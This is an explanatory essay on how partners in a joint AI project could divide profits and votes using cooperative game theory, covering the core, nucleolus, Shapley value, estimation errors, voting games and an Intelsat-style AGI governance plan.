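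Suppose partner 2 acquires a second batch of chips. The project still yields 24 because there are only two power supplies, but partners 2, 3 and 4 can now make all of it without partner 1, so partner 1 must receive nothing. No other group's worth changes. Partner 1 could make 12 with either partner 3 or partner 4, so partners 3 and 4 must receive 12 each, which leaves nothing for partner 2. A coalitionally monotonic rule cannot reduce partner 2's share after this change, so p must already have been 0.

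If partner 4 had acquired a second power supply instead, partner 4 would get nothing by the same reasoning, so 12 − p must have been 0. No value of p meets both requirements. The proof also works for larger partnerships, because the core gives zero to any idle partners we add.

The nucleolus gives each partner 6 at first, but gives partner 2 nothing once it contributes more chips, so partner 2 would do better to withhold them. The Shapley value raises partner 2's share from 6 to 7, but partners 2, 3 and 4 then receive a total of 21, when they could make 24 on their own.

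Izquierdo and Rafels quote Maschler's conclusion that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because it provides incentives, should sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus. They also prove that the conflict between monotonicity and the core remains for rules that allow several divisions, including the least core, so partners cannot avoid it by choosing a rule that doesn't pick a single division.

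The per-capita nucleolus must fail coalitional monotonicity too. Arin gives an example in which one indispensable partner works with five others. Any group of five that includes the indispensable partner can make 4, and all six together can make 10. The per-capita nucleolus gives 5 to the indispensable partner and 1 to each of the others. Then the total rises to 12, and one of those groups of five can now make 8. The indispensable partner belongs to both groups that improved, yet its share falls to about 4.1. The core did not require this drop, because giving the indispensable partner the entire 12 would also have been in the core.

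### Fixed shares, separate increments or occasional losses

The simplest way to avoid such surprises is to fix percentages when the partners sign. If A, B and C turned 50, 40 and 30 into fixed shares of 41.7%, 33.3% and 25%, all three would gain from any growth. But fixed percentages ignore changes in what groups of partners could make on their own. In the case where V rises to 150 and A and B could make 130 on their own, the fixed shares would give the two of them only 112.5, which is 17.5 too little, even though (70, 60, 20) would leave nobody short. The Swedish region's division by population was a formula of this kind. Young and colleagues report that rising costs, slower growth in demand and better estimates of local water supplies later brought it into question.

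Another possibility is to apply the nucleolus to the first year's yield and divide any increase separately. Arin points out that splitting the increase equally keeps the division in the core if it started there and only the total has risen, because every group receives more and none has gained a better alternative.

If the core is empty at the start, splitting the increase equally still lowers every complaint, but it may be slow to remove them all. In the four-partner example, a stable division exists once V reaches 135. If the partners had started from (50, 40, 19, 11) and split the extra 15 equally, A and B together would still receive 2.5 less than they could get on their own, and the shortfall would last until V = 140. The first year's division also becomes harder to defend over time, since it preserves bargaining positions that may no longer exist.

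The third reply is to recalculate the nucleolus every year and accept that some partners may lose. How reasonable this is depends on why they lose. When only the total has risen, nobody needs to lose, so the charter could guarantee that no share falls unless the total falls or a smaller group's worth changes. C would then keep its 21.5 when the four-partner project grows from 135 to 147. The partners would give up only the equal margins that the nucleolus would otherwise produce.

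Extending the guarantee to cover changes in outside options would protect partner 2's original 6 after it brought in more chips. But this would have a much greater drawback, because Young's theorem means that no such guarantee can always be compatible with a stable division. Partners who want to encourage such investment could pay partner 2 directly for the chips before dividing what remains.

### Admitting new partners

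A project can also grow because somebody joins. Suppose A and B already run the AI as a pair and split the 100 equally. C's arrival raises the yield to 120, but the nucleolus then gives B only 40, so B has a reason to keep C out. A and B could instead keep 50 each and give C the 20 that it adds. Neither A nor B would lose from C's arrival, but A and C would together get 20 less than they could make as a pair. This shortfall is twice the largest complaint under the nucleolus.

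Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, study this problem for insurers, companies and governments that pool large risks. They look for rules that form a population-monotonic allocation scheme, a concept Yves Sprumont introduced in 1990. Such a scheme sets a core division in advance for every possible membership, and no existing member's share falls when somebody joins. Recalculating the nucleolus or the Shapley value for each membership does not generally meet this standard.

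Two other rules do so under certain conditions. One divides the gain from pooling in proportion to the risk each member contributes, and the other uses the prices that would arise in a market among the members. Founders can write either rule into a pool's constitution before anyone knows who will apply, because the shares depend only on the current members. The first works, for example, if each member's risk, suitably averaged over the pool, becomes less variable as the pool expands. Blier-Wong and Lauzier show that neither rule works in every case where the other does, so the founders would have to check which one suits the risks they expect.

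A population-monotonic scheme requires every possible group of members to have a non-empty core. These pools meet that requirement if all their members are risk-averse, but a joint AI may not. A, B and C cannot have such a scheme at V = 120, because no division among the three of them is in the core.

At V = 135, A and B can both avoid a loss when C joins, but only if they split their 100 as 55 and 45 from the beginning, because the only core division for all three is (55, 45, 35). If they started with 50 each, B would have to take a cut when C joined. From V = 150, the nucleolus itself would leave neither A nor B worse off when C joins, and from V = 165 it would leave neither of the first two partners worse off, whichever of the three came last.

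## Estimating what each group could achieve alone

All the calculations so far treat the worth of each group as known. But nobody can observe what A and B would make without C unless A and B leave, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimate affects everybody's share.

### How far a wrong figure moves the shares

Suppose A and B persuade the others that they could make 106 as a pair, when the true figure is 100. The nucleolus moves from (50, 40, 30) to (52, 42, 26), while the Shapley value moves only from (45, 40, 35) to (46, 41, 33). In this example, C's share under the nucleolus is

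40 + [v(AC) + v(BC) − 2v(AB)] / 3

The formula for the Shapley value is the same with a 6 in place of the 3, so it is half as sensitive to each estimate. Honest errors also affect the shares. If the estimate for each pair could be off by 5 in either direction, C's share could range from 23⅓ to 36⅔ under the nucleolus and from 31⅔ to 38⅓ under the Shapley value.

The damage to stability is smaller. At (52, 42, 26), A and C together get 12 less than they could truly achieve on their own, and so do B and C. The largest true complaint therefore rises only from 10 to 12.

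Harris and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such errors can shift ε*. The limit uses weights on the coalitions that add up to 1, chosen so that each partner's coalitions have the same total weight. The estimate of ε* cannot be off by more than the largest weighted average of the errors that such weights can give. In the example, the pair AB can have at most half the weight, with the other half on C alone, so an error of 6 can shift ε* by at most 3. Here it shifts ε* by 2.

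A few errors can still change the result greatly in all-or-nothing games. In one of Harris and colleagues' examples, two equal teams supply material to an AI system. The system needs everything from the first team and nothing from the second, but the estimate wrongly treats the second team's material as sufficient too. (The paper's formula has "and" where its result requires "or".) With 20 creators, the estimate is wrong about only one group in a thousand, yet ε* rises from zero to half the total reward, because each of two separate teams now appears able to earn all of it alone. Partners in a joint AI would make the same kind of mistake if they wrongly believed that a second bloc could build a frontier model alone.

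The task is easier if the true game is convex. The partners can then fix an order and pay each one what it is estimated to add when it joins. Harris and colleagues show that no group's complaint can exceed twice the sum of the errors in the estimates along that order. Twelve partners would need only 11 estimates, since they can observe the yield of the whole project. But A, B and C cannot use this shortcut, because their game has an empty core and a convex game always has a non-empty one.

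### Reasons to exaggerate, and possible remedies

When the estimate for AB rises, A and B gain at C's expense, so A wants high estimates for AB and AC and a low one for BC. A can raise the estimates for AB and AC without a partner's help by overstating its technical strength. If both rise by 6, the division becomes (54, 38, 28) and A gains 4.

If every pair exaggerates by 6, the shares return to (50, 40, 30), but the apparent shortfall rises from 10 to 16. The partners might then pay for exit penalties they do not need, or conclude that the project cannot hold together.

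The nucleolus rewards building a real fallback in the same way, but this is worse because it costs money. Suppose any pair can raise what it could make alone by 6 if its two members spend 1.5 each on preparing a rival AI. Under the nucleolus, each of the two gains 2 units, or half a unit after spending, whatever the other pairs do. If all three pairs do this, the shares do not change, each partner has spent 3, and every pair now really does receive 16 less than it could make alone.

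There are several possible remedies, none of them complete:

- **Independent estimates.** Assessors could work from things they can inspect, such as chips, power supplies, staff and the performance of earlier models. This limits what A can claim about its own strength. It does not show how well A and B would work together, and a state may refuse to reveal its best systems even when doing so would raise its share.
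- **Challenges from the partner left out.** C loses twice as much from an inflated figure for AB as either A or B gains, so it has good reason to dispute the figure. It probably also knows the least about what A and B could do.
- **Fines.** If auditors detect one exaggeration in four and cancel the gain when they do, the fine must be more than 2 units for each unit of exaggeration to make lying unprofitable for the pair. Auditors can check a claim about existing equipment, but hardly a forecast about a project that never happens.
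- **A cut-off date.** The charter could ignore any fallback that partners build after they sign. Partners would then have no reason to build one for the sake of a larger share, though they might hurry to do so before signing. A group that built one anyway could still leave, so the agreement has to be binding.

The partners could also choose a rule that is less sensitive to these estimates. Equal division removes the incentive, and the Shapley value halves it. This is a practical argument for those rules, separate from the moral objection to rewarding outside options.

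### When a group's worth depends on the others

Even an honest and well-informed assessor may not be able to give a single figure for v(AB), because what A and B could achieve without C depends on what C does next. C might close its project, join with a newcomer, or start a race that forces A and B to spend more and release their systems sooner.

Game theorists often set v(S) at one of two extremes. The cautious value is what S can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do, and the optimistic value is what S would get if the outsiders responded in the way that was best for S. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies both extremes for groups that care about how everyone else is grouped, and finds that for some kinds of preferences the choice between them makes no difference. With rival AI developers, that choice can determine whether the core is empty.

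Suppose three partners run an AI that yields 120, and a partner acting alone could make nothing. Two partners who leave could make 90 if the third stays out of the market, but only 70 if the third starts a race.

| Assumption | Worth of each pair | Total for the three pairs | Core | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: no race | 90 | 270 | Empty | 10 |
| Cautious: race | 70 | 210 | Not empty | −10 |

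As before, the pairs' combined shares come to 240 however the partners divide the 120. Under the optimistic assumption, at least one pair could make more by leaving, whatever the division, but under the cautious one, an equal split gives each pair 80, which is 10 more than it could make on its own.

A group could also assign a probability to each response. If each pair expects a race with probability p, its worth is 90 − 20p, and the core is non-empty when p is at least one-half. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) uses this approach for larger games, in which a departing group must guess how the outsiders will regroup. When mergers among outsiders hurt the group, its worth falls as it assigns more probability to the least favourable groupings. In the paper, whether the core is non-empty depends on these beliefs.

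The cautious figure can make a project look more stable than it is. Starting a race would be expensive for the third partner and might endanger it too, so the other two may not believe the threat. The optimistic figure can make the project look less stable than it is, because a state that loses two allies and its share of a powerful AI is unlikely to do nothing. A better estimate would assume that the outsiders act in their own interest after the group leaves, but that requires forecasting their choices as well as the group's technology.

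Optimistic figures can also serve as ceilings instead of demands. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) covers problems in which a group does best by going first and worst by going last, as might happen when partners take turns drawing on a limited supply of chips. In these problems, a division that gives no group more than it would get by going first also gives every group at least what it would get by going last. This is because the combined gain is at most v(N) when one group goes first and the rest follow. Holding the first group to its ceiling therefore leaves the rest at least what they would get by going last.

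A departing group may also harm the partners who stay. Suppose that if A and B left, their AI would expose C to risks that C values at −30, so v(C) is −30 instead of zero. The nucleolus stays at (50, 40, 30), because C's own complaint was already far too low to affect it. The Shapley value, though less sensitive to exaggeration about pairs, moves from (45, 40, 35) to (50, 45, 25), which gives A and B 10 more units between them because they could harm C.

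*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty when people must choose how to share a burden, for example by picking a landfill site at random with suitable odds. A group cannot act alone here, since any site it prefers may harm somebody else. The paper proposes two versions of the core.

The completion core takes the cautious approach to estimating what a group could achieve alone. A group controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the population, and each member assumes that people outside the group will use the rest in whatever way is worst for that member. Cookson and colleagues trace this idea to 1963 work by Robert Thrall and William Lucas on games in which a group's worth depends on how outsiders organise themselves.

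Under the bounded-externality core, a group's objection is harder to sustain the more it harms outsiders. When two people out of three object, any reduction in their own costs is enough if the third person's costs stay the same. If their plan would double the third person's costs, they must at least halve their own. For a joint AI, this rule would discount a breakaway group's claim according to the risk the group imposes on everyone else. But the bounded-externality core can be empty, and in one example with two people, the only choice it permits gives one person the worst possible outcome for certain. The completion core guarantees each person a weak minimum standard of treatment.

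### Estimating worths by running the system again

Machine learning researchers have the most experience of estimating coalition worths on a large scale, because they can remove some of a system's data or features, run it again and measure how well it does. *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) proposed using the least core to divide credit among features or training examples, at a time when nearly everyone used the Shapley value. Each feature or example is a player, and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained only on that coalition's features or examples.

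With hundreds of players nobody can test every coalition, so they test a random sample and solve the least-core program with only those conditions. They prove that, with high probability, all but a small fraction δ of coalitions then fall short by no more than ε*. The number of tests required grows in proportion to

(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

where Δ is the chance that the method fails. In a synthetic task with 200 training examples, an exact answer would require testing all 2^200 coalitions, and two methods for estimating the Shapley value would need 2.17 million and 11.05 million tests to settle. When Yan and Procaccia allowed each method only 5,000 to 50,000 tests, the least core was better at picking out the most and least valuable examples.

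No comparable shortcut exists for the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia prove that any deterministic method that closely estimates the complaints of most coalitions may need a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of players. In trials with 10 to 14 features, small samples were enough to satisfy nearly all the conditions of the least core, but even with large samples, the nucleolus estimates got most coalitions' complaints wrong by more than 0.01, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1.

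A guarantee that covers most coalitions is less reassuring when partners can leave. If the sample in the three-partner example contained every coalition except AB, the program would show no shortfall, yet it would give C between 80 and 90 units and leave A and B together at least 60 short. Sampling would not save a small partnership much work either. For twelve partners, with a 1% allowance and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 150,000 tests, ignoring a constant factor, but only 4,094 coalitions matter.

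Harris and colleagues search for dissatisfied groups instead of relying on one random sample. Their method finds the best division for a few groups, looks for another group that this division leaves too far short, adds that group to the program, and repeats until the search finds no more. For one version of this search, the number of tests needed for the same kind of guarantee grows roughly with n²/δ instead of n/δ², so it needs fewer tests when δ is very small.

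They tested the method on questions that a language model answered from 10 or 32 documents, with each document representing a creator. To measure the worth of a group of documents, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash answer from those documents alone, then used a second call to grade the answer. On an established set of questions with 32 documents, the search needed about 2,200 calls to match the result that Yan and Procaccia's method reached with 8,192. Asking the language model to suggest groups that were probably underpaid typically cut this to between 64 and 145 calls, though often with larger shortfalls.

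Even the best divisions on the established questions left some groups about 0.64 short, when the whole answer was worth 1. Documents that can substitute for one another can produce a gap this large. If three documents each contain the full answer, each could earn the whole reward alone, so the best division gives each a third and leaves each two-thirds short. The figures are also noisy, because the model sometimes answered from its own knowledge. To reduce the effect of such mistakes, Harris and colleagues ignored the largest 1% of shortfalls.

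Their results also show that the choice of groups to examine affects which documents receive credit. When the language model suggested the groups, irrelevant documents almost never received credit, but in some versions up to 47% of the documents that contained the answer received none. Random sampling missed only 3.6% of those documents but gave credit to 72% of the irrelevant ones. Advisers who list only the breakaway groups they find plausible could likewise overlook a partner's best alliance and give that partner too little.

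### Harmful contributors and the choice within the least core

A second line of research uses the least core to explain a model's output. *Seeing Through Distractions* treats the parts of an image as players. The worth of a group of parts is the score a classifier gives a chosen label when shown only that group. Some parts raise the score when little else is visible but lower it when the rest of the image is visible too. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a nearly sufficient set of parts reduced the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still received a credit of 3.60 under the Shapley value, compared with 0.85 under the least core.

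The least core keeps such credit down because every allocation in it obeys a simple limit:

x(D) ≤ v(N) − v(N∖D) + ε*

D is any player or group, and N∖D is everyone else. D can receive at most what the whole group would lose without it, plus ε*. The ceilings on the shares of A, B and C in the three-partner example apply this limit to single partners. The Shapley value has no such limit because it also averages over small groups.

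The study first tested the idea with an artificial clue, a red marker placed on every dog picture and 30% of cat pictures. For most of the 100 cat pictures tested, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did. The study then tested 354 naturally occurring misleading regions for one classifier and 108 for another. These regions were chosen because they helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the tests do not show how common the problem is.

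The limit applies to every allocation in the least core, but individual credits can still differ greatly. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* shows this with six players. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and together earn a bonus of 60. Two harmful players contribute 5 each, but the presence of either cancels the bonus, so all six together are worth 50.

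| Player | Shapley value | Solver's first answer | Most equal allocation | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, contributes 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, contributes 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, contributes 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, contributes 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Harmful | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Harmful | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest complaint | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

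The allocations in the last three columns are all in the least core. The solver's first answer rewards one of the two harmful players and arbitrarily gives one useful player 44. The most equal allocation, which Harris and colleagues also use, identifies both harmful players but does not reflect the differences between the useful ones. The nucleolus gives each useful player its contribution plus 7.5. Partners who write only "the least core" into a charter would leave much of the division to their software.

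Sampling coalitions makes harmful players harder to find. In 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players, the study scored how well each method ranked the harmful ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The most equal allocation scored 1.00 with every coalition included, 0.97 with half of them and 0.88 with a tenth. Its score for ranking useful players was still 0.98 with a tenth of the coalitions. Sampling can easily miss a harmful effect that appears only in a few valuable coalitions.

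The study therefore keeps all the coalitions and approximates the nucleolus instead. In place of the largest complaint, it minimises

η log Σ exp(complaint / η)

where the sum runs over all the coalitions. As η approaches zero, the largest complaints dominate the sum, and the answer approaches the nucleolus. At any η, the largest complaint is at most η log M above ε*, where M is the number of coalitions. For one game with 16 players the approximation took about 5 seconds. An exact method took an average of 36 minutes when it finished, and half its runs did not finish within an hour. This saves computing, but it still requires an estimate for every group.

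The choice of allocation within the least core seems to matter less in some practical tasks. When the researchers removed the training examples given the most or least credit and retrained a model, the approximate nucleolus usually did better than the most equal allocation, but by at most half a percentage point of accuracy on average.

### Learning the worths during cooperation

Researchers can also estimate worths while the players are still learning to cooperate. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained teams of software agents that earned rewards together. A neural network learned to estimate each group's worth by predicting the future reward from the group's actions. The training method then used the largest complaint under these predictions to adjust each agent's credit.

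Li and colleagues compared their method with four others on six battle maps from the video game StarCraft. On one hard map, their method won about 80% of the time and the next best about 50%. On the hardest map, it won more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for the next best and no more than 20% for the other three. In a separate game in which eight predators hunted four prey, their method learned quickly, but an older method performed best by the end.

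These results show that complaints based on learned worths can help to train a team, but the researchers compared only game results and did not test whether the predicted worths were accurate. The training step uses only the largest complaint, so the method is closer to the least core than to the full nucleolus, despite its name. The agents had no interests of their own and could not leave, so winning more often is not evidence that self-interested partners would accept the shares.

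### What partners can borrow from these methods

Yan and Procaccia point out the main obstacle. A researcher can retrain a model without certain features, but nobody can find out what a company would have achieved with only some of its employees. A political partnership is even harder to test, because governments cannot dissolve it 4,094 times to see what each group would build, and even one real departure would change the relations between those who remained.

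The limit that Harris and colleagues place on estimation errors still applies, because it does not depend on where the estimates come from. If the partners can agree on a margin of error for each estimate, they can calculate how far off ε* might be, and do so before spending money on an exit penalty.

Partners can also use the search for underpaid groups. They could publish a provisional division and invite any group that thinks it could do better alone to present its case. Assessors would check each claim, recalculate the shares and repeat until no credible objection remained. A dozen partners might then need a few dozen careful estimates instead of thousands of rough ones. The groups that come forward will be the ones with something to gain, so assessors should also examine groups that stay silent, especially those whose members are too poor or too distrustful of each other to prepare a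 joint case.

The project could test some technical contributions directly. For example, it could train a small model without A's data and measure how much worse the model performs. This would give some indication of what B and C could do without A, but after a real split they could also buy other data, hire new researchers or find another ally. The test would therefore tend to understate the worth of B and C, and so give A too large a share.

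## Dividing votes and control instead of money

Partners in a joint AI also have to decide what it does, for example which models to release and which goals to train into them. The least core and the nucleolus can help the winning side share out the money, contracts or posts that a decision often brings, but they are much harder to apply to the decision itself.

### Coalitions that win or lose

In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to decide and 0 otherwise. The 1 stands for whatever the winners can share. Suppose three partners have one vote each and any two can decide. The core is empty, as it was for the market that any two partners could capture. The pairs' complaints average 1/3 under every division, so the largest is always at least 1/3. Equal shares make each pair's complaint exactly 1/3, so ε* = 1/3.

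Suppose one partner has 3 votes, four others have 1 each, and a decision needs 4 votes. The large partner can win with any small one, and the four small partners can win without it. The small partners are interchangeable, so if the large one receives a, each small one receives (1 − a)/4. The four small partners together have a complaint of a, while the large partner and one small partner have a complaint of 3(1 − a)/4. Raising a increases the first complaint and reduces the second, so the larger complaint is smallest when the two are equal, at a = 3/7. The nucleolus therefore gives the large partner 3/7 and each small one 1/7.

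The Shapley value depends on how often a partner's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. The large partner does this if it arrives second, third or fourth. If it arrives first, its 3 votes are too few to win, and if it arrives last, the other four have already won. All five positions are equally likely, so it receives 3/5 and each small partner receives 1/10. The four small partners could take the whole prize together but receive only 2/5 of it, so their complaint is 3/5 instead of 3/7.

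### When shares match votes

The nucleolus in this example is the same as each partner's share of the votes. Bezalel Peleg showed in 1968 that the nucleolus is itself a valid set of voting weights when a game meets two conditions. First, whenever the partners split into two sides, exactly one side must win. Second, the game must be homogeneous. *Fishburn Numbers Count Homogeneous Games* (2026) defines a game as homogeneous if some choice of votes and quota describes it and gives every winning coalition with no members to spare exactly the quota. When both conditions hold, the nucleolus also matches the smallest whole-number votes that describe the game, according to *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011).

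The nucleolus shares may differ from the vote shares in the charter. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (Kurz, Napel and Nohn, 2013) gives an example with votes of 6, 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 8. The partner with 6 votes can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together. Votes of 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 3 have the same winning coalitions, so the nucleolus gives 2/5 to the first partner and 1/5 to each of the others, even though they hold 4, 3 and 2 votes.

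A, B and C would have the same problem if they turned their money shares of 50, 40 and 30 into votes. Under majority rule any two of them can decide, so the nucleolus gives each a third of the benefits. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, or 80, A can win with either of the others, but B and C together have only 70, so A has a veto and the nucleolus gives it everything. Peleg's result does not apply here, because neither side wins when A votes against B and C.

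Admitting a new partner can have equally abrupt effects. In another case from Kurz and colleagues, one partner has 1 vote, all the others have 2, and a decision needs more than half. With two others, any two partners can win, so the small partner gets a third. With three others, its vote never makes a difference and it gets nothing. With four, any three partners can win and it gets a fifth. Luxembourg's vote likewise never made a difference in the early Council of the European Economic Community, where it had 1 of the 17 votes.

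These jumps fade when there are many voters and none is large. Kurz and colleagues prove that the differences between the nucleolus and the vote shares, added up over all voters, are at most

2w / min(q, 1 − q)

where w is the largest voter's share of the votes and q is the quota as a share of the total. If nobody has more than 1% and a simple majority decides, the differences add up to at most about 4 percentage points. In practice, far fewer voters may be enough. *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* (2021) reports an experiment with random whole-number votes from 1 to 20 and quotas between a quarter and three-quarters of the total. With 18 players, the computed least-core allocation was proportional to the votes in every case.

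The partners cannot use these calculations to decide how many votes to assign, because the votes and the quota are inputs. Working backwards from the desired shares may not help either. If three partners use weighted votes and a quota above half, the nucleolus can only give everything to one partner, half each to two, or a third each to all three. No choice of votes will divide the benefits 50 to 40 to 30. The calculations also don't measure whether the winners made a good decision.

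### What a vote would cost to buy

The nucleolus can, however, indicate what each partner's vote is worth to an outsider. Kurz and colleagues explain that it arises as a set of equilibrium prices in models where lobbying groups compete for voters, such as the one in Shubik and Young's *The Nucleolus as a Noncooperative Game Solution* (1978).

*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) analyses a related model in which two lobbies bid in turn for legislators' votes, and the first makes an offer only if it will deter the second from responding. Suppose the legislators are the five partners above, they care only about the money, and the second lobby would spend up to 1 to win. The first lobby must then pay at least 1 in total to every group that could hand the decision to its rival. The cheapest way is to pay ¾ to the large partner and ¼ to each small one,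 for a total of 1¾. These payments are in the same proportions as the nucleolus. A lobby that followed the proportions of the Shapley value would need to spend 2½, because if it spent less, the second lobby could afford to win over the four small partners together.

Bargaining among the voters can also lead to the nucleolus. Montero (2001), in *The Nucleolus as a Consistent Power Index in Noncooperative Majority Games*, studies bargaining in which a randomly chosen player proposes each division. If a player's chance of proposing equals its nucleolus share, its expected share of the prize can also equal its nucleolus share.

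In the example, the large partner proposes three times in seven, pays one small partner 1/7 for its vote and keeps 6/7. A small partner who proposes can pay 3/7 either to the large partner or to the other three small ones. If it chooses the large partner a quarter of the time, the large partner expects

3/7 × 6/7 + 4/7 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 3/7

as before. The Shapley value does not have this property. If the large partner proposed three times in five, the small partners would find it too expensive and always turn to each other, and it would expect about 53% of the prize instead of 60%. Kurz and colleagues describe the laboratory evidence on these predictions as mixed.

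### A choice that everyone has to live with

The partners can divide contracts and money after a vote, but not the AI's goals. If the AI puts medicine first, it does so for all of them, and a partner who wanted something else cannot receive part of another's satisfaction. The partners could pay each other to accept a goal, and the earlier rules would then apply again, but some states will not sell their say over security or a model's values.

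Without such payments, a single number can't describe what a coalition could achieve, so game theorists use the set of all combinations of utility that its members could secure. The usual excess becomes unreliable because it needs a common unit of utility, as the next table shows. In this example, any two of the three partners can decide, and a pair's complaint is the highest total utility it could get from any priority, minus the total it gets from the chosen one.

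| Priority | A's utility | B's utility | C's utility | Largest complaint of a pair | Same, with B's figures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Energy | 9 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Defence | 5 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 16 |

With the original figures, all three priorities tie. If B reports its utilities on a scale twice as large, the rule selects energy, B's favourite, even though B's preferences have not changed. Two utility functions represent the same preferences whenever one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, as Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They study people who delegate decisions to AI agents, and compare preferences by first converting every utility function to a standard form, which they say can be done in many ways. Setting each partner's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1 would remove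 B's advantage here, but it would also give a partner with a mild preference as much weight as one whose security is at stake.

Pechersky explains in *Proportionality in NTU Games* that Ehud Kalai took a more general approach in 1975, setting conditions that any measure of a coalition's complaint should meet. The measure should depend only on what the coalition's own members receive, fall when all of them do better, and change continuously. It should be zero exactly when the members are at the limit of what they could secure for themselves. Any such measure can be used to define an ε-core and a nucleolus that keep much of their usual structure.

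But many measures meet these conditions, and they can select different outcomes. Pechersky quotes Maschler's 1992 remark that the main issue was deciding what should replace the excess. Iñarra and colleagues still called the extensions "somewhat problematic" in 2019.

Pechersky's own measure is the largest factor by which a coalition could multiply the utility of every member at once. If the AI puts medicine first, B and C have utilities of 5 and 9, but with defence they could have 9 and 15. B's utility would rise by a factor of 1.8 and C's by 1.67, so the measure is 1.67. Doubling B's figures would not change it. In the matching version of the ε-core, no coalition's factor may exceed 1 + ε. The nucleolus still exists under fairly general conditions, but it may contain several outcomes. If the partners in the table must choose a single priority, all three priorities remain tied.

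### A core for shared decisions

The calculation for B and C assumes that two partners can take over the whole AI. An alternative is to give each group only as much influence as its size warrants. Cookson and colleagues review a version of the core for public goods that does this. Each outcome is a lottery over the alternatives, or equivalently a way of dividing the AI's time between them. A coalition S out of n partners has an objection to an outcome x if some other outcome y satisfies

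(|S| / n) × vᵢ(y) ≥ vᵢ(x)

for every member i, with at least one strict inequality. Here vᵢ is partner i's utility, which cannot be negative.

Two partners out of three can therefore claim two-thirds of the AI's time. If the project works only on medicine, B and C get 5 and 9, but they could devote their two-thirds to defence and get 6 and 10. This gives them an objection, and by symmetry some pair has the same objection to working only on energy or only on defence. An approximate core would count an objection only if it improves every member's position by more than a chosen factor. Here that factor must be at least 10/9, C's improvement from 9 to 10. It plays the role of ε, but it is a ratio, so nobody has to compare a unit of B's utility with a unit of C's.

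Giving each priority a third of the time removes the need for any allowance. Every partner then has a utility of 9⅔, and no group has an objection. More generally, Cookson and colleagues recount that the core always contains the outcome x that maximises the product of the partners' utilities. For any alternative y, the average of the ratios vᵢ(y)/vᵢ(x) over all partners is at most 1. If a group S had an objection to x in favour of y, the ratio for each of its members would be at least n/|S|, and higher for one of them. Those members' ratios would then add up to more than n, so the average over all partners would exceed 1.

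The product's own weakness is that adding the same number to all of B's figures changes the best mix, although multiplying them by any positive number does not. If B adds 10 to its utility for each priority, the best mix becomes about 73% medicine and 27% defence, and B's favourite gets no time. B now looks better off whatever happens, so the rule does less for it. The partners would need to agree on what zero utility means, such as the situation in which the AI does nothing for them.

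The method also works only when partners can mix their choices. They can divide computing time between medicine and energy, but they cannot release a model's weights for only a third of the year. They could decide on the release by lottery, but few governments would accept that. The method also leaves out the harm that some choices do to partners, because this definition of the core covers only benefits.

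It treats bargaining power very differently than the nucleolus does, because a group's claim depends on how many members it has. A partner therefore gains nothing from being able to build a rival AI. Partners who think this is unfair to large investors could instead measure each group by its share of the investment.

### Shares and votes in a plan modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's published plan for an AGI project covers both profits and votes. Votes follow equity, and the United States would hold 52% of the equity, so it could decide ordinary business alone. The plan would deliberately give other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions, so that the United States will accept the project and the project can act quickly.

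Those major decisions include which company builds the AI, what goals it has and when to deploy it. They need two-thirds of the votes. The United States has a veto because the other holders have at most 48%, but it needs almost 15 percentage points from them to pass a decision. The eight other founders have exactly 15% between them. If they hold equal amounts and nobody else has votes yet, the United States needs all eight, because losing one would leave it with 65.1%.

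All nine founders would then be indispensable, and the nucleolus of the voting game would give each a ninth. But if another country bought about 1.6% of the equity, it could replace any one founder except the United States. Only the United States would still be indispensable, so the nucleolus would give it everything.

| Decision | Who can decide | Nucleolus of the voting game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | The United States alone | All to the United States |
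| Major, only founders voting | All nine founders together | 1/9 to each founder |
| Major, after another country buys 1.6% | The United States with enough others | All to the United States |
| Decrypting the model's weights | Any six founders | 1/9 to each founder |

The second and third rows assume that the two-thirds threshold counts all equity. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and it is unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries that stop training frontier models would carry votes. If the threshold counts only equity with votes, the founders' 67% would at first be all of the voting equity, and the United States would hold 78% of it. The United States could make even major decisions alone until non-founding countries held more than 11% of the total equity. Forethought's main text guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft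 treaty in the appendix omits that requirement.

The last row of the table concerns physical control. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and giving each founder a part. Decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founders, or any six of the nine, with or without the United States. Any four other founders could therefore stop the United States from using the weights. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. These arrangements might limit the United States more than the voting rules do.

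The core for shared decisions would give members other than the United States more say over ordinary business than a simple majority rule, which lets the United States direct all of the AI's time. Even if the core measured groups by equity, holders of 48% could claim the right to direct almost half of that time.

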